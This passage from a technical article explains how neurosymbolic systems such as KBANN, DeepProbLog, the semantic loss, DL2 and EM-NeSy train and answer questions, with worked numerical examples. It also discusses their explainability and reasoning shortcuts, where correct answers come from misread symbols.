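None of these systems calls a separate reasoner when it answers a question. A trained KBANN network computes weighted sums, and TensorLog multiplies vectors by matrices. Symbolic programs are used earlier, to set up these computations. KBANN's translator turns the rules into network connections, and TensorLog's compiler turns each type of question into a sequence of operations. The Neural Theorem Prover runs its backward chainer once for goals of a given form, such as a predicate with two constants. This produces a fixed network of distances, minima and maxima that can be used with any predicate and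 constants in that form.

Logical Neural Networks have no such division, because the neurons carry out the inference themselves by making passes up and down the formulas. Logic Tensor Networks fit the description least well. They only evaluate functions to answer an ordinary question, but the refutation test starts a new optimisation for each statement. Their rules also work mainly through the training loss, as in some composite systems, so it is debatable whether they count as monolithic.

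The systems differ in what training can change. KBANN and C-IL2P encode rules as weights, which training can alter like any others. In Logical Neural Networks, training can reduce a premise's influence but cannot turn an "and" into a different connective. TensorLog fixes the order of the matrix products and changes only the weights of facts. Logic Tensor Networks keep the formula as written but change what its predicates mean, so a rule may read the same after training but mean something different.

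## How does a system with a separate reasoner learn and answer?

A composite system keeps its rules in separate software, so the network contains no neurons or matrices that stand for them. The rules can still shape the network, but only through the loss. Under direct supervision, the network has labels for its own predictions, and the loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss}=\text{label loss}+w\times\text{logic loss}$$

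The label loss compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and $w$ sets how much the rules count. The parallel and stratified forms calculate the logic loss differently. Under indirect supervision, only the reasoner's conclusion has a label, so a single loss has to train the network through the rules.

### Two models that answer the same question

In the parallel form, a network and a logical model might each estimate how likely Bob is to like Star Trek. The network uses his viewing history, and the logical model uses rules about friends and similar films. These rules have exceptions, so each has a weight. In Markov logic, a widely used language for weighted rules, breaking a ground rule of weight 2.2 makes a world $e^{2.2}\approx 9$ times less probable. If the premises of the friendship rule are true and no other rule bears on the question, Bob is nine times as likely to like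 the film as not, a probability of 0.9.

Training then reduces the difference between the two predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_N\,\|\,P_L)=\sum_y P_N(y)\,\ln\frac{P_N(y)}{P_L(y)}$$

Here $P_N(y)$ and $P_L(y)$ are the probabilities that the network and the logical model give to answer $y$. The divergence is 0 when they give every answer the same probability. If the network gives a probability of 0.6 that Bob likes the film and the logical model gives 0.9, the divergence is 0.31. Its slope with respect to the network's estimate is −1.79, so it pushes the estimate up during training. If Bob did like the film, the label loss has a slope of −1.67 and also pushes the estimate up. If he didn't, the label loss has a slope of +2.5, which outweighs the rule when $w=1$, so the estimate falls, but more slowly than it would without the rule.

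A whole distribution carries more information than a single label. The survey by Feldstein and colleagues gives the example of a network that has to name what a person in a picture is doing. If the person is crossing a street, "walking" is a smaller mistake than "dancing", but an ordinary label loss does not distinguish between them. A logical model that assigns walking a much higher probability than dancing steers the network toward the smaller mistake.

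Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, proposed an early version of this arrangement. They call the network the student and construct a teacher by adjusting the student's own predictions to fit the rules:

$$q(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{-C\lambda(1-r(y))}$$

The student gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and the teacher gives it $q(y)$. The value $r(y)$ is the degree to which the rule holds if the answer is $y$, $\lambda$ is the confidence in the rule, and $C$ is an overall strength, which Hu and colleagues set to 6.

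One of the paper's rules concerns film reviews. In a sentence of the form "A but B", the part after "but" usually determines whether the whole sentence is positive. Suppose the student gives "The acting is poor, but the story is wonderful" a 0.4 probability of being positive and gives the second clause 0.9. By the paper's formula, the rule holds to degree 0.95 if the sentence is positive and 0.55 if it is negative. With $\lambda=1$, the exponential factors are 0.74 and 0.067, and the teacher's probability for "positive" is 0.88.

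The student trains on a mixture of the true label and the teacher's 0.88. The label has all the weight at first, because a teacher built from an untrained student is unreliable, and the teacher's share then grows. The software recalculates the teacher at every step because each step changes the student.

After training, either the student or the teacher can answer. On a standard set of film reviews, the network without rules was right 87.2% of the time, the student 88.8% and the teacher 89.3%. The gap between student and teacher was wider in marking names in text, where rules link neighbouring words. For example, the middle of an organisation's name can't directly follow the start of a person's name. On a score that penalises both missed names and false alarms, the network without rules got 89.6, the student 89.9 and the teacher 91.2. On this task, the student gained only a small part of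 the rules' benefit through training, and the rest required applying the rules to each new sentence.

The survey by Feldstein and colleagues describes this method differently from the original paper. In the survey, the student learns from the teacher's single most probable answer, and only the student makes predictions. In the original paper, the student imitates the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher usually predicts better than the student.

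Hu and colleagues also trained the corrected output directly, without a separate student. The corrected output reached 88.3% on the film reviews, but the network inside it scored only 85.1% on its own, less than the network trained without rules. It seems that a network can come to depend on the correction if its output is always corrected during training.

Feldstein, Jurčius and Tsamoura (2023), in *Parallel Neurosymbolic Integration with Concordia*, keep a full logical model and let it contribute to the answer. A third, trainable component called a gating network receives the same input as the main network and outputs a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The system's prediction is

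$$P(y)=g\,P_N(y)+(1-g)\,P_L(y)$$

With $g=0.3$ and the earlier estimates of 0.6 and 0.9, the result is 0.81. The gate learns from the labels which model to favour for each input. Feldstein and colleagues contrast the gate with an earlier system that multiplies the two distributions, as if the models were independent sources of evidence. If both models give 0.8, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.94, which is overconfident when both rely on the same data.

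Concordia can also pass information from the network to the logic. An added rule, "if the network predicts this rating, the user will give this rating", makes the network's output one more piece of evidence with its own weight. For each labelled example, the software updates the rule weights, then the network and finally the gate. Without labels, it drops the gate and the label loss, keeps the rule weights fixed and trains the network only on the divergence.

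In the experiments, the logical part used Probabilistic Soft Logic, a language for weighted rules with fuzzy degrees of truth, which suit ratings. Adding the rules raised one network's average accuracy at recognising group activities from video from 89.7% to 92.8% when it trained on the full dataset. For film ratings, the rules reduced the prediction error of a specialised recommendation network only from 0.891 to 0.889. These results combine the effects of the divergence term and the gate, so they don't show how much the logical model adds when the system answers.

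### A penalty for broken rules

In the stratified form, the logical part only measures how well the network's outputs satisfy a formula. Suppose a network predicts which of three films Bob will watch tonight, and we know he will watch exactly one. The network has a separate output for each film and assigns the films probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4.

Treat the outputs as independent probabilities and imagine drawing a possible world from them. Of the eight worlds, three satisfy the formula:

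| Film watched | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.336 |
| Only the second | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Only the third | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.096 |

The total, 0.468, is the weighted model count of the formula. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, take its negative logarithm as the penalty:

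$$L(\varphi)=-\ln\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi)$$

For Bob's films, this semantic loss is $-\ln 0.468\approx 0.76$. It would be 0 if the network assigned probability 1 to one film and 0 to the others.

The logarithm makes the penalty consistent with ordinary training. If the formula is just "Bob watches the first film", the count is 0.7 and the penalty is $-\ln 0.7$, the usual loss for that label. Xu and colleagues include this agreement among their axioms, along with the requirement that a stricter formula never has a smaller penalty. They prove that only the semantic loss satisfies all their axioms, up to a constant factor.

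The slopes of the loss with respect to the three outputs are −0.09, 0.77 and 0.81, so training raises the first output slightly and lowers the other two more strongly. The formula contains no information about which film Bob prefers, so it reinforces whichever film the network currently scores highest, even if that film is wrong. If Bob watches the third film, a label can correct this, because the slope of $-\ln 0.4$ is −2.5, which outweighs the 0.81 when $w=1$. On unlabelled examples, the formula still pushes the network towards a definite choice.

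Listing worlds soon becomes impractical, so the software compiles the formula into an arithmetic circuit. For "exactly one", a circuit can go through the films in order, tracking the probability of no film so far and of exactly one so far. After the first film these are 0.3 and 0.7. After the second they are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. After the third, the probability of exactly one is 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.468. The circuit's work grows in proportion to the number of films, whereas listing the worlds, as in the table, means multiplying $n$ numbers for each of $n$ films.

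Such a circuit is correct if it meets two conditions. The alternatives it adds must exclude each other, or it would count some worlds twice. The parts it multiplies must have no variables in common, or it would treat one fact as two independent ones. The original formula usually meets neither condition, so it must be compiled. An upward pass through the finished circuit gives the probability, and a downward pass gives all the slopes. Each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but for some formulas the circuit is very large.

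The semantic loss depends only on which worlds satisfy a formula, so equivalent formulas always have the same loss. Fuzzy penalties lack this property. In product fuzzy logic, for example, a statement with truth 0.7 falls to 0.49 when it is joined to itself with "and". Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one". The first was always 1, so it had no slope, and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1.

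*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) introduces a different penalty that avoids flat regions of this kind. It is built from comparisons between numbers. The penalty for "$a\le b$" is the amount by which $a$ exceeds $b$, or 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for "$a=b$" is the distance between them. The system adds two penalties for "and" and multiplies them for "or". The total is 0 exactly when the constraint holds.

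For Bob's films, the constraint can require the outputs to be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). The distances from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 add up to 0.9 for the first option, 1.9 for the second and 1.5 for the third, so the penalty is 0.9 × 1.9 × 1.5 ≈ 2.57. The penalty isn't a probability or the logarithm of one, and it depends on how the constraint is written. Stating the whole constraint twice would double it. A user might instead require the outputs to add up to 1, which gives a penalty of 0.3 but allows an output of one third for each film.

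Fischer and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two outputs that should both be 1 but are both 0.2. Probabilistic Soft Logic uses the Łukasiewicz "and", which stays at 0 until the outputs add up to more than 1, so the slope is 0 and training can't start. DL2's penalty is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, with a slope of −1 for each output. The semantic loss also has a usable slope, −5 for each output.

DL2's main attraction is the range of constraints it can express. For example, a network that generates images of galaxies should preserve the total brightness of its input, which is a constraint on real numbers rather than on true or false atoms. Another constraint applies to an image classifier with separate classes for babies, boys, women and so on. The combined probability of these classes must be below a small threshold or above a large one. If the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95 and the combined probability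 is 0.4, the penalty is the product of the distances to the two thresholds, 0.35 × 0.55 ≈ 0.19. Gradient descent on this penalty lowers the probability towards 0.05, the nearer threshold.

DL2 can also apply a constraint to inputs outside the training set. During training, it changes an input, within set limits, to look for a case that breaks the constraint. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the violation, and repeats the two steps.

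Any of these penalties affects the network only during training. Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss on a network that finds shortest paths through a 4 × 4 grid, with one output for each edge. The penalty raised the share of answers that were valid paths between the required points from 7% to 70%. The share of completely correct answers rose from 6% to 29%, although the share of correct edges fell from 86% to 83%. The network had learned to choose edges that fit together, but nothing checked its answers afterwards, and 30% of them still weren't valid paths.

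### Answers that come from the reasoner

Under indirect supervision, the network identifies symbols and the reasoner draws the conclusion. The standard example is the addition of handwritten digits, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, used to test their extension of a probabilistic logic language. The program needs one rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z)  if  digit(X, A) and digit(Y, B) and Z = A + B
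```

X and Y are images, and A and B are the digits they show. The neural predicate `digit` gets its probabilities from a network that takes one image and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The training data are pairs of images labelled with the sum of their two digits, but not with the individual digits.

Suppose the label for a pair is 3. DeepProbLog first grounds the rule for this question, which leaves four ways to reach the sum: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. These four are the explanation set. DeepProbLog rewrites the set as a formula, compiles it into an arithmetic circuit and puts the network's probabilities into that circuit.

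Let the network give the first image 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 0, and the second image 0.8 for 2 and 0.2 for 3. The combinations 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 then have probability 0, and the other two give

$$P(\text{sum}=3)=0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2=0.74$$

The loss is $-\ln 0.74\approx 0.30$. Like the semantic loss, it is the negative logarithm of a weighted model count. But the formula here changes with the label, while the semantic loss uses a fixed requirement on the network's outputs.

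To find the slopes, DeepProbLog carries two things through the circuit, each probability and its rates of change. When it multiplies 0.9 by 0.8, it also records that the product changes by 0.8 for each unit of the first factor and by 0.9 for each unit of the second. When it adds products, it adds their rates of change. This gives the "Slope" column:

| Reading | Network's probability | Slope of P(sum = 3) | Probability given that the sum is 3 |
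|---|---|---|---|
| First digit is 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.973 |
| First digit is 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.027 |
| Second digit is 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.973 |
| Second digit is 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.027 |

All four slopes are positive because each reading belongs to a valid explanation. But the probabilities for one image have to add up to 1, so they can't all rise. The network's last layer, softmax, turns ten raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the software carries the slopes back through this layer, the slope of the loss for each score is the network's probability minus the probability in the last column, which is the share of each explanation divided by the total, for example 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973.

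For the first image, the slope is 0.9 − 0.973 = −0.073 for the score of 1 and +0.073 for the score of 0. For the second, it is −0.173 for the score of 2 and +0.173 for the score of 3. A training step therefore raises the probability the network gives to 1 for the first image and to 2 for the second. The second image gets the larger correction because the network gave 2 a lower probability than it gave 1. Ordinary training then carries these slopes back to the network's weights, without the logic software needing access to the weights or the network needing access to the rule.

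At the start of training, the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1. Each of the four explanations for a sum of 3 then has probability 0.01, so the sum has probability 0.04. A pair with this sum shows only that each digit is between 0 and 3. But a sum of 0 or 18 has a single explanation, so it labels both images exactly. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn what a 3 looks like from pairs that sum to 3 and contain a zero. Some other tasks have no examples with a single explanation, and the network can then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong symbols still produce the right answers.

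After training, the same program answers questions about new images. With the digit probabilities above, it assigns a probability of 0.74 to a sum of 3, 0.18 to 4 and 0.08 to 2. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares this with an ordinary network that sees both images and predicts the sum directly. The ordinary network learned more slowly and was less accurate because it had to handle 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only had to recognise ten digits. With a rule for carrying, DeepProbLog can also add longer numbers without further training.

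Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, describe NeurASP as a counterpart of DeepProbLog that uses answer set programming. An answer set program describes the conditions that a solution must meet, and its answer sets are the solutions. There may be none, one or several. For example, a program that seats two guests on two chairs has two. This suits puzzles and scheduling, where a chain of rules from facts to a single conclusion would be awkward. As in DeepProbLog, the network supplies probabilities for the basic facts, and training raises the probability of the observed result.

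Abductive learning trains the network on corrected symbols instead of gradients from the reasoner. Abduction means reasoning from a conclusion back to facts that would explain it. Suppose the network reads two images as 1 and 3, but the label gives their sum as 3. A logic program then looks for a revision that matches the label. It could change the 3 to a 2 or the 1 to a 0. If it changes the 3, the second image gets the pseudo-label 2, and the network trains on that label as if a person had provided it.

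According to the survey by Feldstein and colleagues, the original method does this for many examples at once. It hides some of the network's predictions and has the logic program fill the gaps consistently. It repeats this with different groups of examples, keeps the largest group it can make consistent, and trains on the resulting symbols.

The network's probabilities can help choose the revision. If the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 0, and the second 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 2, then 1 + 2 has probability 0.36 and 0 + 3 only 0.06. A system that picks the more probable revision trains the network to classify the second image as a definite 2. DeepProbLog's training step would instead move the network's probabilities for that image towards 0.86 for 2 and 0.14 for 3, because the less likely explanation may be right.

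### Training without a slope through the reasoner

Gradient descent can train the network in all these systems, even though adding whole numbers, searching for a revision and solving a puzzle aren't differentiable operations. Training needs gradients with respect to the network's weights, and there are several ways to obtain them without differentiating the reasoning itself. Marra and colleagues call it a common misconception in the field that the symbolic component must be differentiable.

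In DeepProbLog, the rule only selects which products go into the sum 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, and the slopes come from those products. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works for any fixed symbolic function, including an ordinary computer program, as long as the system can compute the probability of its output. Abductive learning doesn't need this probability, because the logic program produces pseudo-labels and the network trains on them as on any other labels, without passing the slope through the reasoner.

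Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, connect the two approaches. Their method uses expectation maximisation, an established statistical procedure for learning about variables that nobody observes. In the expectation step, the reasoner takes the network's probabilities and the label and computes the posterior, which is the probability of each combination of symbols given the label. For the two digits, the posterior is 0.973 for (1, 2) and 0.027 for (0, 3). In the maximisation step, the network treats these numbers as fixed soft labels and takes a gradient step towards them:

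$$L=-\sum_z P(z\mid\text{label})\,\ln P_N(z)$$

The sum runs over all combinations $z$ of symbols. Seibt and colleagues prove that, if the posterior is exact, this loss has the same gradient as training through the reasoner. In the digit example, the soft label for 1 on the first image is 0.973 and the network's probability is 0.9, so the slope for the score is 0.9 − 0.973 = −0.073, as before.

The advantage is that the system can use any software that finds or estimates the posterior. The simplest method is to sample. If the system draws 100 pairs of digits from the network's probabilities, on average 72 will be (1, 2), 18 will be (1, 3), 8 will be (0, 2) and 2 will be (0, 3). It keeps the 74 whose sum is 3, and the proportions among them approximate the posterior. This stops working when almost no samples fit the label. A network that predicts 81 digits will almost never produce a valid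 sudoku, so Seibt and colleagues weight each sample by the share of the constraints it satisfies.

Their experiments confirm the theorem for exact inference. On adding four-digit numbers, EM-NeSy reached 92.5% and the equivalent system with slopes through the reasoner reached 92.2%. But a version that kept only the most probable explanation averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Seibt and colleagues suggest that this version gets stuck in poor solutions. When all explanations are about equally likely, it picks one arbitrarily and trains the network to predict it, which makes the same choice more likely next time. Definite pseudo-labels carry the same risk, although abductive learning can reduce it by looking for consistency across many examples.

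Some reasoners return a solution without probabilities. Suppose a network predicts from a map that two routes will take 3 and 4 minutes. A solver picks the first route because it is faster, but the label shows that the second is right. Changing the predicted times slightly doesn't change the choice, so the true slope is 0.

Marra and colleagues describe a method that treats the solver as a black box and estimates a useful slope with one additional call. It shifts the costs in the direction that should reduce the error. In the example, a shift of 2 changes the costs from 3 and 4 to 5 and 2, and the solver now chooses the second route. The difference between the two solutions, divided by the size of the shift, gives slopes of −0.5 and +0.5 for the two costs, so gradient descent raises the first cost and lowers the second. The shift has to be large enough to change the solver's choice. With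 a shift of 0.3, the costs would be 3.3 and 3.7, the solver would choose the first route again, and the slopes would still be zero. I-MLE, a related method, changes the scores at random, calls the solver repeatedly and learns from the differences between its solutions.

These estimated slopes differ from the real ones, which are 0 almost everywhere, but they give the network a direction in which to change. They lack the exactness that EM-NeSy has when its posterior is exact.

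### What is left after training

The training method only partly determines whether a system uses its reasoner to answer. In most forms of direct supervision, designers discard the reasoner after training. Under indirect supervision they have to keep it, because the network produces only symbols.

| System | What the logic contributes to training | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-student | Predictions to imitate | The network, optionally corrected by the rules |
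| Concordia | A second prediction to approach | A gated mixture of the network and the logical model |
| Semantic loss, DL2 | A penalty for broken rules | The network |
| DeepProbLog, NeurASP | The probability of the labelled result | The reasoner, from the network's probabilities |
| Abductive learning | Corrected symbols as labels | The reasoner, from the network's symbols |

The two designs handle rule changes differently. If Bob may now watch two films in an evening, a network trained with the semantic loss for "exactly one" will keep favouring single films until it is retrained. In DeepProbLog, a programmer can replace addition with multiplication, and the same digit network will support the new task immediately. But the reasoner has to run for every question. Hu and colleagues recommend using the student network without the rules when checking the rules takes a lot of computation or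 requires information that isn't available for new examples.

Dickens and colleagues base their own classification on this difference. They put the semantic loss under "learning from constraints", a group of methods that do no symbolic reasoning at prediction time. They put DeepProbLog and NeurASP in another group, which keeps an explicit representation of the knowledge during both training and prediction. That group also includes TensorLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which Feldstein and colleagues' survey classes as monolithic. By Dickens and colleagues' criterion, DeepProbLog is closer to TensorLog than to the semantic loss, although the survey calls both DeepProbLog and the semantic loss composite.

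## Which design lets people see why it reached a conclusion?

"Explainability" covers three questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. When a system predicts that Bob will like Star Trek, a person might ask what rules it follows in general, which facts and rules led to this prediction, or whether the symbol likes(alice, star_wars) in the explanation accurately represents Alice's opinion of the film.

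Feldstein and colleagues recommend a monolithic system if explanations are crucial. They call a monolithic network built from a logic program "fully explainable" because people can write out everything it knows as rules and trace any prediction back to the rules that influenced it. They see only limited gains in explainability from composite systems, where people can at best inspect the reasoning step and the network stays as opaque as before. They base this ranking on the architectures, not on measurements.

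### When the wiring no longer matches the rule

The argument holds for KBANN before training. The neuron for "Bob likes Star Wars" has a weight of 4 for his friendship with Alice, a weight of 4 for her liking of the film, and a threshold of 6, so it needs both premises. Suppose training changes the weights to 6.5 and 2.5 and leaves the threshold alone:

| Friends | Alice likes it | Output before training | Output after training |
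|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Friendship alone now gives 0.62, which counts as true. The neuron has the same name and the same two connections, but the original rule no longer describes it. If Alice dislikes the film, the rule predicts "off", but the neuron is on. An explanation based on the rule would be unfaithful, meaning it would describe a different computation from the one that produced the answer. Feldstein and colleagues note that most monolithic methods don't guarantee that training preserves background knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with "fully explainable".

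Rule extraction remedies this by working out new rules from the trained weights. For a single neuron, the obvious method is to find the smallest sets of inputs that exceed the threshold by themselves. In this example there is one such set, which gives the new rule "Bob likes Star Wars if he is friends with Alice".

The computation this requires grows quickly, because a neuron with 20 inputs has about a million sets to check. The extracted rules can also be unreadable. If all 20 weights are 4 and the threshold is 38, any ten inputs are enough, which makes 184,756 separate rules. A single rule, "at least ten of these twenty", can replace them all, but only because the weights are equal. Training rarely leaves them equal, so the extractor has to round them, and the rules then differ from the network.

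Rule extraction can also miss the combined effect of many small weights. Suppose the two premises keep their weights of 4, but ten of the connections that KBANN adds at weight zero grow to 0.3 each. An extractor that ignores such small weights will recover the original rule, which requires both premises. But if all ten inputs are on, they contribute 3, and with the bias of −6 a single premise gives 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, an output of 0.73.

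Extracted rules also treat every premise as either true or false. In the trained neuron above, friendship is sufficient if its value is 1. But if friendship is the conclusion of another rule and has a value of 0.88, the neuron's output is only 0.43.

Feldstein and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation to extract rules from deep logic networks, which are stacks of Boltzmann machines. Its running time grows with the number of layers and the square of the number of neurons per layer. Each rule equates an atom with a combination of other atoms and has a confidence value. But the method treats each layer separately, and in deep stacks the rules become harder to interpret and either take more computation or are less accurate.

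Logical Neural Networks largely avoid this problem, since their "and" neurons remain "and" neurons and each weight shows how much a premise matters. Each bound comes from a particular formula, so a person can trace it through the upward and downward passes. Among the wired networks, this design comes closest to the explainability promised in the survey.

### Proofs that depend on distances

TensorLog is also fairly easy to trace. The vector between its two matrix products lists Bob's friends, so a person can work out how much each friend contributed to his score for Star Trek. This does not show where the weights came from, and training may have changed them.

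The Neural Theorem Prover's output looks like an ordinary proof. In the earlier example, it shows which rule and facts the system used to conclude that Bob likes Star Trek. But the step from Star Wars to Star Trek rests only on the distance between two learned vectors. The individual numbers in those vectors have no labels, so a reader can't tell whether the films are close because they share a genre or because the same people rated both. Feldstein and colleagues acknowledge that this matching obscures the reasoning and makes the system less explainable, so their general verdict doesn't apply to one of their main examples.

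The prover's learned rules have a similar weakness. Suppose the vector for a predicate in a learned rule is a distance of 0.3 from fatherOf and 0.4 from motherOf. A user who labels the predicate with the nearest name will think the rule is about fathers. But the prover matches the predicate to fatherOf with a score of 0.74 and to motherOf with a score of 0.67, so it applies the rule to mothers almost as strongly.

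In Logic Tensor Networks, anyone can still read the formula "every science fiction fan likes Star Trek" after training. But they would have to understand a neural network to find out what the system now counts as a fan, just as they would in a composite system.

### What an explicit reasoner reveals

Marra and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the survey. Their 2026 paper ties transparency to an explicit reasoner, and they regard systems with neural predicates as typically interpretable by design. In the DeepProbLog example with two handwritten digits, the probability that the digits sum to 3 came from adding the probabilities of two readings of the images, as 1 and 2 or as 0 and 3. An explanation that lists these readings with their probabilities is faithful because it repeats the actual calculation.

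A person can also correct the symbols. If someone can see that the first digit is a 0, they can set its probability to 1. The reasoner then gives a sum of 2 a probability of 0.8 and a sum of 3 a probability of 0.2, without retraining. The correction can also serve as a new training example.

Marra and colleagues attach two conditions. First, the reasoning must not be too complex. A sum of 9,999, for example, can come from 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and nobody would read that many explanations. Second, the network and the rules must give the symbols the same meaning. Even when both conditions hold, the trace doesn't show why the network read the first image as a 1. Marra and colleagues suggest studying that step with separate methods, such as identifying the circuits inside the network that carry out a computation.

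This defence applies to indirect supervision. Under direct supervision, no trace remains once designers discard the reasoner. A network trained with the semantic loss may output both "red light" and "stop", but it computes "stop" directly from the image, not from its "red light" output, even though the two look like a reason and a conclusion. People can check whether the outputs agree with the traffic rules, but agreement doesn't show that one caused the other.

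Concordia is an exception because it keeps its logical model. In the earlier example, 0.63 of the final 0.81 came from the logical model, and a person can trace that part to the model's rules. But the gate that sets the shares is also a trained network, and no rules explain how it sets them.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A trace can be faithful and still mislead if its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to this problem, known as reasoning shortcuts, uses the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data contain dashcam images and the correct action, but no labels for pedestrians or lights. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light always gets the action right, so training doesn't correct it. When somebody steps into the road and no light is red, the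 car stops, and the trace accurately records that the system stopped because it reported a red light.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with other rules. An ambulance, for example, may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, and with the same network it would fail to stop for them.

The formal definition compares the true symbols with those the network reports. Let $g$ be the true symbols in an image, $\alpha(g)$ the symbols the network reports, and $\beta$ the function that derives the answer from symbols by the rules. A reasoning shortcut is any $\alpha$ that changes at least some symbols but satisfies

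$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose the car has three symbols (green light, red light and pedestrian) and may go only if there is a green light and neither of the others. Of the eight combinations, one means "go" and seven mean "stop". A sufficiently flexible network can map each "stop" combination to any of the seven, which allows 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543 mappings. Only one is correct, but all of them give the right action, even if the training data include all eight combinations.

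Other tasks have shortcuts only because the data are incomplete. Suppose a system learns addition from just two labelled pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. The first new pair forces it to read the 5 correctly, and the other digits follow. Digit addition has no shortcuts if the data include every possible sum and the network reads each image separately, so this standard demonstration of DeepProbLog is unusually safe.

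Marra and colleagues show that a small change is enough to remove that safety. In their variant, the system gets three images of digits and only the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

Shortcuts harm explanations and any reuse of the symbols, but they don't lower accuracy on the training task or make the answers break the rules. People who need only correct answers under fixed rules can ignore them.

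### How often the symbols go wrong

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured this harm for several kinds of system. They scored the final answers and the intermediate symbols separately, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. In each cell below, the first number is for answers and the second for symbols:

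| System | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |

In the digit task, each training pair has two even digits or two odd ones, so a model can learn shortcuts that give the right sums without identifying the digits correctly. DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but misread almost every digit, and it used only about half of the ten digits in its answers. A trace of its reasoning would therefore have been worthless as a description of the images.

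Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks that have shortcuts, so these numbers don't measure how common the problem is in practice. The symbol scores for the plain network are also less certain, because it doesn't output symbols, so the researchers had to estimate them from its internal activity.

They also tested the driving systems under new rules that allow a vehicle to cross red lights in an emergency. The answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog, from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks, and from 0.93 to 0.47 for the plain network. The scores of the two systems with explicit rules fell less, even though their symbols were poor.

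A concept bottleneck is a useful comparison because it has named symbols but no given rules. One part of the network predicts the symbols, and a simple layer, usually a weighted sum, learns to derive the answer from them. Designers train the symbols on labelled examples, which in this benchmark meant labels for some of the symbols in 100 digit examples, 20 shape examples and about 700 driving examples. The bottleneck predicted the symbols best on all three tasks, probably because neither of the logic-based systems had symbol labels. Its answers on the shape task were by far the worst, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to a final layer too simple for the logic.

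### Whether compiled systems are exposed

The benchmark includes one system from each side of the survey's division, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, and both had poor symbols. This follows from the definition of a shortcut, which depends only on the rules, the data and the mappings a network can learn. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains that if two systems use the same rules and both follow ordinary logic when symbols are definitely true or false, any shortcut with definite symbols works equally well in both. The systems can differ only when the network gives symbols intermediate values, which fuzzy and probabilistic logic treat differently.

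Researchers have also found shortcuts in SATNet, which does all its reasoning inside a network. Neural Theorem Provers plausibly have them too, according to the same introduction. Compiling the rules into a network therefore does not prevent shortcuts.

Some compiled systems avoid the problem because they don't have to recognise anything. TensorLog can work from a database in which people have already recorded who likes what. In the promoter task, KBANN's inputs are the letters of a DNA sequence, so it can't misidentify them. But KBANN's intermediate concepts, such as "contact", have no labels, and training can change both the rule that defines "contact" and the rules that use it.

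That resembles a joint reasoning shortcut, in which a system learns wrong symbols, wrong rules or both. For example, a system might be trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, using only even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs. It could represent even digits as 0 and odd ones as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Such joint shortcuts can greatly outnumber ordinary ones. Labelling the symbols doesn't fully remove them, because a system can learn the right symbols and still combine them by the wrong rule.

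### Confidence in the wrong symbols

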